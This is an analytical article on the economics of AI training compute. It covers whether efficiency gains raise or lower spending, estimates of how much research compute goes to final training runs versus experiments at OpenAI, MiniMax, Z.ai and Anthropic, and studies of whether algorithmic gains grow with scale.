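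Amodei also told Patel that he expects spending on each new model to level off eventually, while algorithms keep improving. The industry's compute is growing about threefold a year, and he doesn't expect the economy to grow nearly that fast, so at some point "you run out of money in the economy". Once a developer is spending all it can raise, the shape of V matters much less. Each saving then goes into a better model at the same cost, which is the weaker claim in his 2025 essay.

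### How fast the largest runs have grown

The cost of training frontier models has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the compute used by a factor of 5. Epoch AI estimated in its November 2026 update that training compute for the five largest models had grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, using better chips, and training for longer.

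In an earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at its release. They counted the value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity. This cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gave a similar growth factor of 2.5, but costs about twice as high. The most expensive run was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million, and they projected that the largest run would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

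Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4 times a year gives a cost of about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, while growth of 3.5 times a year gives about $4.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around $500 million, which works out to just under threefold growth a year since GPT-4. However, the GPT-4 and Grok 4 estimates may not count the same things.

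Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run itself. They assign only part of the purchase price to the run because the chips were still useful afterwards. A developer that halves the compute for a run therefore frees up time on chips it has already paid for or rented in advance. It can sell that time, use it to serve customers, or train something else, which helps to explain why savings rarely show up as smaller budgets.

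Epoch AI's 2025 essay treats the history of AI spending as strong evidence for the reinvestment argument. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly, which the essay says flatly contradicts the idea that better algorithms must reduce spending. This history rules out the simplest form of that idea, but it doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase.

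If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips deliver 49% more compute per dollar, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. By a rough calculation, b would have to be about 0.46 for this alone to make budgets grow 3.5 times a year, which means a tenfold increase in effective compute would make a model nearly three times as valuable. If algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, b only has to be 0.32, and the same increase in compute only has to double the model's value. These numbers aren't absurd. But V can also rise because more people have found uses for AI or because investors have become more optimistic, and in the logarithmic case the rise in V would account for all the growth in budgets. The historical record can't separate these explanations, because efficiency and enthusiasm for AI rose together.

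The largest training runs can't keep growing by a factor of 5 a year indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If the world's stock of AI chips grows at a similar rate, the largest run's share of that stock would roughly double each year, or grow somewhat more slowly if runs also get longer.

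### Coal, cars and computers

People who expect spending to rise often cite the Jevons paradox, named after economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked it after DeepSeek's releases. Epoch AI's essay supports Nadella's conclusion but not his analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that people use somewhat more energy when its use becomes more efficient, but not enough to cancel the saving. According to the essay, the effect also varies by market. More efficient water use has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money.

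The relevant quantity in the essay is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending, and if it is below 1, a smaller share. We can't tell from the analogy with coal whether the elasticity for AI is above or below 1.

Computers are a closer comparison, and spending on them has both risen and fallen as a share of GDP while computation got cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing grew from a negligible part of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000. Its share then fell, and Epoch AI puts computing hardware at about 0.6% now. One explanation in the essay is that the market became saturated,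 much as the owner of a smartphone gets little from a second one.

This is the best historical evidence against the reinvestment argument, because in 1999 the data would have seemed to support it strongly, with forty years of cheaper computing and a rising share of spending. The reversal was fairly mild, though. Spending on computing still grew modestly in absolute terms after 2000, so budgets grew more slowly than the economy but did not shrink as they do in the last row of the table.

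Epoch AI expects AI to be different because it might do much of the work that people do. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so if AI replaced human labour completely, spending on compute could rise about 100-fold from today's 0.6%. That argument depends on AI becoming a good substitute for workers across most of the economy. Epoch AI accepts that if progress stalled at roughly the level of today's chatbots, nearly everyone would soon have a good enough one and better algorithms would reduce spending.

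### The run that got smaller

GPT-5 is an apparent counterexample. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of its GPT models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to keep up that pattern. Under the chip, utilisation and price assumptions used earlier for a 10^25 FLOP run, that would take about 430,000 H800s running for 90 days and cost $1.9 billion. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for either model, so this comparison rests on Epoch AI's estimates.

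The immediate cause was a large gain in efficiency. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same overall performance. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

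On the reinvestment argument, OpenAI should have applied the new methods to a model at least as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it couldn't do so in time. Reinforcement learning needs carefully built tasks, which take months to collect, and a larger model makes each experiment slower and more expensive. OpenAI was also under pressure to move quickly because Anthropic's models had consistently beaten its own at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

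The simple model treats A as a number that multiplies any amount of compute, but a new method may at first work only on small runs. Until its developers learn to scale it up, spending more on the final run brings little benefit. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates based on press reports of the company's projections.

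Epoch AI predicted that the pause would be short. Developers were increasing post-training compute as much as tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, further increases in post-training would mean a larger total. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fit this prediction. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as describing its training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive as saying that 400,000 will follow. This only partly confirms the prediction, because total compute also depends on how long the run lasted.

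GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute, so compute for these models grew at most about 1.6 times a year. The largest runs grew 5 times a year, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly produce better models than smaller runs at other companies.

### Customers who settle for less

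What customers pay for should eventually show whether the value of ability is levelling off. Ramp, a corporate spending company, tracks what American businesses buy. In August 2026 its economist Ara Kharazian began to describe weaknesses in the case that AI revenue will keep growing.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Frontier models' share of those tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, but remained higher than at the start of July. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for their staff. Spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August among the top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian said August holidays might explain the drop. A month later, in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*,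 he ruled out holidays because token use had risen while spending on tokens had hardly grown for two months.

Big Technology, a newsletter, took the fall in frontier models' share from 53% to 45% as a sign that people no longer need the best models, and pointed to Meta's Muse agent, which works well without one. But it reported the percentages as shares of dollars, when Ramp had measured tokens. Frontier models' share of spending has held up better, at 67.7% in September and 69.5% in October, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Combining the September figure with the 45% share of tokens suggests that businesses were paying about 2.6 times as much for a frontier token as for a standard one. Customers would not pay that premium if they saw no benefit in the extra ability.

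The October figures also allow a rough test of how buyers respond to lower prices. The average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, while total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If both numbers describe the same purchases, businesses bought about 29% more tokens. That is very close to the logarithmic case, where use rises just enough to keep spending flat as prices fall. But this is only one month of data, and part of the fall in the average price came from customers switching to cheaper models. New uses would also have raised demand at unchanged prices, so the response to lower prices alone was probably weaker than these figures suggest. For example, customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

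An earlier study of a different market, *State of AI* (2026), found that overall demand responds little to price. It analysed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Businesses with critical tasks pay for expensive models, while hobbyists choose cheap ones. But the study found some evidence of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people used for so many more tasks that total use went up.

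Customers' moves to cheaper models don't necessarily reduce the value of large training runs. Most of the cheaper models in Ramp's data come from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, and when a developer distils a small model from a very large one, sales of the small model help pay for the large run. But the premium customers pay for the frontier model is the most direct payment for extra ability, and price competition at every level would make it harder to recover the cost of a run several times as expensive as the last.

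Even if demand levelled off, training runs might not shrink straight away. Developers order compute well before they know how much customers will use, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a company buys $100 billion of compute a year, expecting to use half for customers and half for training. If customers buy less than expected, the company has more compute left for training, and it trains stronger models at a loss.

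## What do AI developers spend research compute on besides the final training run?

In Amodei's example of a company that divides its compute between customers and training, "training" covers more than the final run. The rest of the spending on research compute goes to experiments, which account for between 77% and 90% of the total at the three companies where Epoch AI has tried to separate them from final runs.

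Developers use research compute to test ideas, because they don't know in advance which ones will work. They can start with small models, which are cheap to train, and repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, because results from small models don't always hold for big ones. Before the final run they also do "derisking" runs, which are rehearsals meant to reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix.

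Developers use some research compute to generate synthetic data. This means running a model rather than training one, but it still counts as research because the examples go into training the next model. Some compute goes to basic research not tied to any planned model. Some goes to runs that crash or give disappointing results, and a developer may fully train a model and then decide not to release it.

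Epoch AI estimates experiment compute as a whole, not how much goes to each of these uses. It subtracts its estimate of what the final runs of released models cost from a total taken from company documents or press reports about them, so any error in either number carries over into the result.

### OpenAI's $5 billion

The total for OpenAI in 2024 is partly an estimate. Journalists who saw documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September reported that it was spending $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it counted the research compute as $2 billion of spending and added the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion. It combined the two because OpenAI hasn't explained how it distinguishes training from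 research.

The two-year assumption doesn't matter much. With a three-year spread, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall from 9.6% to 8%. With no spread, the total would be $4 billion and the share would rise to 12%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch AI considers the totals roughly right because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly lost a lot of money.

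To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. It estimated, for example, that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the models they were built on. It then converted FLOP into dollars, much as in the $19 million example in the first section.

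For GPT-4.5, there was better evidence about the hardware than about the number of FLOP used in training. That evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million. That is probably most of the roughly $480 million spent on all final runs, which make up 9.6% of the research bill. If all three numbers were at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or nearly a quarter of the research bill.

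Chip counts allow a rough check on the dollar figures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. At a steady growth rate, it averaged about 214,000 chips, or 78 million chip-days over the year. About 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to research, which would be roughly 57 million chip-days. GPT-4.5's run would have used 7.7 million of those, or 13%. Epoch AI's estimate from the dollar figures is 8%, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but it is still small.

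OpenAI's total spending on research compute can be estimated for 2025, but there is no new estimate of the share that went to final training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. It divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so research would have taken a little over $8 billion, close to the $9 billion OpenAI had projected. For the share spent on final runs, Epoch AI's September 2026 article still refers to the 2024 estimate.

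The share spent on final training runs may well have fallen since. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was probably smaller. If OpenAI spent the same $480 million on final runs in 2025, that would have been only about 5% of its budget for the year.

### What two Hong Kong listings add

An estimate for one company in one year is limited evidence. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu used those accounts to repeat the estimate.

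| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The dollar amounts for final runs follow from the shares.

A developer pays for a model's compute months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compare spending in each period with the cost of the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, these are all the models it released in 2025. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb. If the real lag is longer, they are dividing the cost of these models by spending from too late a period, which makes the models' share of spending look too small at a company whose spending is growing fast. OpenAI's figure is less sensitive to the lag because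 GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, well inside the year.

Denain and Wu don't know the price MiniMax or Z.ai paid per chip-hour, the utilisation, or the FLOP used to train some of the models, so they estimate the cost of the final runs with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculates the cost, repeating this 50,000 times. The median result is their estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain it is.

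In each round, the program uses one price and one utilisation for all the models, because Denain and Wu think both depend mainly on market conditions at the time. A high price therefore raises the cost of every run in that round. If the program used a separate price for each model, high and low values would partly cancel out, and the total would look more certain than it is.

The treatment of reinforcement learning is less clear. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric mean of the lower range is about a third of that of the higher one, so using the lower range roughly triples the estimated cost of any reinforcement learning in a final run.

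#### The video model

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They put this at about 40% of what MiniMax spent on final runs, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. The two can differ because middle values from a simulation don't have to add up. They consider the large figure reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue.

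Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, which is nearly the same as the other two companies' shares. Denain and Wu point out that this estimate is too low because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. If Hailuo also took 32.7% of the research compute, the remaining total would be about $95 million and MiniMax's share about 18%.

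#### Doubts about the totals

The totals are less certain than one would expect from audited companies. In a separate comparison of company budgets, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months that include those nine. If Epoch AI's figure is right, the twelve-month total could be up to about $189 million, and the share of final runs could be as low as 17%.

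The estimates for Z.ai are similarly hard to reconcile. The budget comparison puts its spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the previous half-year. Spending could have grown more than fivefold in six months, but the two estimates more likely cover different things. Z.ai's total also includes only fees to outside compute providers and excludes the hardware Z.ai owns, so its true share is probably a little below 12.3%.

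These problems affect the exact percentages more than the main finding. Final runs would need to cost several times the estimates to make up most of the research spending at any of the three companies. The data can't support comparisons between companies, such as the idea that MiniMax spends less on experiments because it learns from others' work.

### Shares of spending and shares of operations

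These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, while people debug code, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. Engineers have good reason to keep the chips busy during a long final run.

Suppose final runs take 10% of spending and reach 30% of the chips' peak speed, while experiments reach only 15%. Each dollar then buys twice as many operations in a final run as in an experiment, so final runs account for 18% of all operations. If experiments reach only 10% of peak speed, that share rises to 25%. These utilisation figures for experiments are illustrative, as Denain and Wu argue only that experiments use chips less efficiently. The gap in efficiency should narrow as developers put more reinforcement learning into final runs, because reinforcement learning also keeps chips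 well below their peak speed.

So a claim that "90% of compute goes to experiments" may be right about the budget and wrong about the arithmetic.

### Anthropic's prospectus

More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

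Serving customers took $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both leaves the $5.93 billion quoted earlier for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That is at least 66% of the total, compared with about 52% in the first half of 2025. The share OpenAI spent on research instead fell from about 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025.

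Some of that increase may be due more to a limited supply of compute than to choice. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it would probably have spent more on serving them if it could.

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Neither outlet reports a figure for Anthropic's final runs. If those runs took the same share as at the other three companies, they would have cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion in those six months, but this is only an extrapolation.

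An older estimate shows how research compute compares with the rest of the budget. Epoch AI's comparison of company budgets covers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, with all amounts here in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
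| Other costs | Included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies, making up 42% of spending at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent two to three times as much on it as on staff. Anthropic's figures are the least certain because they come from press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections. But its projected revenue was close to the $4.6 billion that Hindustan Times gives for the year, which makes the other projections somewhat more credible.

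Anthropic's compute bill has kept growing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion.

Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company buys such compute when demand exceeds the capacity it ordered in advance, and typically pays more per unit for it. Much of the spending increase may therefore have gone to serving customers or to higher prices, so it does not show that research spending tripled in six months.

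### What a cheaper final run does to the bill

A developer that halves the cost of its final run cuts its research bill by much less than half. If final runs make up 10% of the bill, halving their cost lowers the bill by 5%, or $250 million on a bill of $5 billion. Even eliminating their cost would lower the bill by only 10%.

The saving is larger if the method also makes experiments cheaper. If s is the final runs' share of the bill and e is the fraction of experiment compute whose cost the method also halves, then

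saving = ½ × [s + (1 − s) × e]

The table compares a share of 10% with MiniMax's 22.6%.

| Experiment compute that also becomes half as expensive | Saving if final runs take 10% | Saving if final runs take 22.6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11% |
| A quarter | 16% | 21% |
| Half | 28% | 31% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If final training runs account for 10% of a developer's compute spending and experiments account for the rest, halving the cost of one ninth of the experiments saves as much as halving the cost of every final run. Total spending therefore depends far more on the cost of a typical experiment than on the cost of the final run.

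How much cheaper a more efficient training method makes experiments depends on the method and on how researchers work. If they train each test model until it reaches a certain loss, a method that gets there with half the operations halves the cost of the test. If they train each one for a fixed number of steps and compare the results, the test costs the same unless they shorten it. A better optimiser doesn't make synthetic data cheaper to generate, because that cost comes from running a model, not training one.

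In the $5 billion example, if the experiments to find the method used more than $250 million of compute, the savings on final runs alone wouldn't cover that cost within a year. The method could still be worth finding, because the developer can reuse it in later years and because most developers would rather train a better model than spend less.

Doubling the compute in the final runs adds only 10% to the bill if experiments stay the same. This helps explain why a developer already spending billions of dollars on experiments would put an efficiency gain into a bigger run, although a bigger run may also require bigger experiments.

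The shares can also be used to estimate research compute spending from the reported cost of a single training run. If the unconfirmed $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking were right, and Moonshot divided its research compute like one of these three companies, it would have spent between $20 million and $48 million on research compute for the model. The estimate is rough because the shares cover a whole year of a company's runs and experiments, and a developer can use what it learned from one experiment in several models.

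## Are efficiency gains larger in larger training runs?

The three-year calculation in the first section used the same compute-equivalent gain for a given method in a run of any size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces that single gain with a function, f(C). A new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the new method shifts the scaling curve left without changing its slope. If f grows with C, the new curve is steeper, and the method is a scale-dependent innovation. For some abilities f may be undefined, because the old method levels off before reaching them.

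The power-law curve from the first section shows what makes f grow. Suppose the old method follows L = L∞ + k / C^α and the new one follows L = L∞ + k′ / C^α′, with the same floor. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (k / k′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If the new exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as both curves hold. Even a small increase in the exponent, from 0.08 to 0.10, makes the gain grow as C^0.2, so it is about 16 times larger in a run with a million times the compute.

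### Small changes to small models

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A model with that loss is weak, with about as much uncertainty as a choice among 200 equally likely next tokens. The target in the NanoGPT speedrun is 3.28, which is equivalent to a choice among about 27 tokens.

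The biggest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. A newer optimiser, AdamW, saved a factor of 1.67 over an older one. Rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order, saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function saved 1.17. Changing the schedule that sets the size of parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

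These savings don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components put back at once. The separately estimated savings for those components multiply to 3.55, but the retro model needed only 1.33 times the compute of the modern one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. They attribute the gap to modern components working well together, so that removing just one does unusual damage.

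But the shortfall depends on the measurement method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing the training curves of individual models instead gives 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found results closer to simple multiplication in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained scaled-down copies of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each method needed to match the loss of an unmodified model. If a method never matched it, they compared how many steps the two models took to reach the method's best loss.

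| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

On the smaller model, the separate gains of the top three methods multiply to 3.65, but their measured combined gain is 3.48. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account by one of the paper's co-authors, rounds the combined gain to 3.5 and gives the model's size as about 165 million parameters, which doesn't match either size in the paper.

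These three methods help at every size, as Sanderson and colleagues' classification implies, but their combined gain falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size. A parallel shift would keep the gain constant. Short runs may be part of the reason for the drop, since a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 steps to converge. Whatever the cause, the 3.5 figure can't be assumed to hold for a large run.

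FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation, in which a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones, so that the chip spends less time moving data. The number of operations hardly changes. Training the larger model took 320 minutes with FlashAttention and 484 without it. FlashAttention raises utilisation in the cost formula from the first section, so it saves money but doesn't count as algorithmic progress.

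### Methods that only pay in large runs

Multi-query attention, by contrast, did better on the larger model. A Transformer normally runs several sets of comparisons between tokens in parallel, each with its own stored data. Multi-query attention makes them share some of that data to save memory. Its gain on the smaller model was 0.67, meaning that the unmodified model matched it with two thirds of the compute. On the larger model the gain was 0.93. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, went from 0.52 to 0.96.

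Neither method had a gain above 1 at either size, so the claim that their gains exceed 1 in larger runs depends on extrapolating from two points. The reported losses are also hard to reconcile with the gains. With either method, the larger model reached a lower loss than its unmodified version, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition. If the losses are right, the trend is stronger than the reported gains suggest. Multi-query attention became popular because it makes a trained model much faster at generating text, rather than for any training gain. In the original 2019 experiments, the time per token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

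#### From LSTMs to Transformers

The best evidence for a steeper curve is Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

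They put the floor at a loss of 1.9. To get from 3.4 above the floor to 2.5 above it, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs about 98 times as much compute and a Transformer about 27 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows from 7.9 to 29. (The 7.9 is the same measurement as before, because 3.4 above the floor is a loss of 5.3.)

The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as shifting the scaling curve without changing its slope. Even the small difference between the exponents would roughly double the efficiency gain if it held over a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

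Other research gives some support to the idea that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the curves imply a gain of about 77. Ho and colleagues had attributed a gain of 60 to the switch to the Transformer, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20 to 50 from the translation tests in the original Transformer paper. In those tests, the smaller Transformer matched a rival that had used 23 times as much compute, and the bigger one matched a rival that had used 52 times as much. The second rival was an ensemble of several models, which makes the Transformer's advantage look larger. Still, all these estimates are well above 7.9, as expected if the gain grows with compute.

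#### Splitting compute between parameters and data

The gain from a better training recipe can also depend on the size of the run. In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this rule in 2022. Under their version, called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it, the same increase means about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

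The two rules give similar models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but increasingly different ones in larger runs. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives one of about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, which is a factor of about 1 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The formula assumes that developers had followed the Kaplan rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues don't know which rule the developers of many older models followed, so the real gains may have been smaller.

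### From 7.9 to 3,360

At a small scale, Gundlach and colleagues can account for very little of the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues found between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' 7.9-fold gain, combined with estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), comes to about 76-fold.

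To see whether scale explains the difference, Gundlach and colleagues extend their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the curves give a total efficiency gain over an LSTM of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains from individual changes multiply, they use logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
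|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts models and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88%. The researchers suggest that the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000 could come from data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small methods they didn't test.

The top two rows are less independent than they look. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve of the retro Transformer, which follows the Chinchilla rule, and used their formula to calculate how much worse the Kaplan rule would have done. They never trained a Transformer with the Kaplan rule. Nearly all of the 88% therefore depends on the slopes of two fitted lines, one for LSTMs and one for retro Transformers.

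#### How far the lines stretch

Those lines are long extrapolations. The largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual formula of 6 × N × D, but its line extends to about 100,000 times that much compute. Epoch AI's Anson Ho objected to the same extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper, and added that how much gains depend on scale might itself change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter. They kept the fitted values at 10^16 FLOP and made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, which gave total gains from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the slope without holding that point fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this is a less sensible test because it also changes the losses in the range they measured. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case. Their share is less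 sensitive to the slopes than the total is, because a steep LSTM–Transformer gap produces a much larger gain than the combined 2.6× from everything else.

The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, so errors are more likely to come from the experimental setup. Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers but have done very little work on how to scale LSTMs, which might do better at larger sizes with enough tuning. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an older optimiser long seemed unsuitable for Transformers until researchers found settings that closed most of the gap.

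The models are also very small. About 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters are in the table that converts tokens into numbers, which is a very small part of a modern model. Kaplan and colleagues got their rule wrong partly because they fitted small models and left this table out of their count. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the counting mistake by measuring operations directly, but slopes from small models can still mislead.

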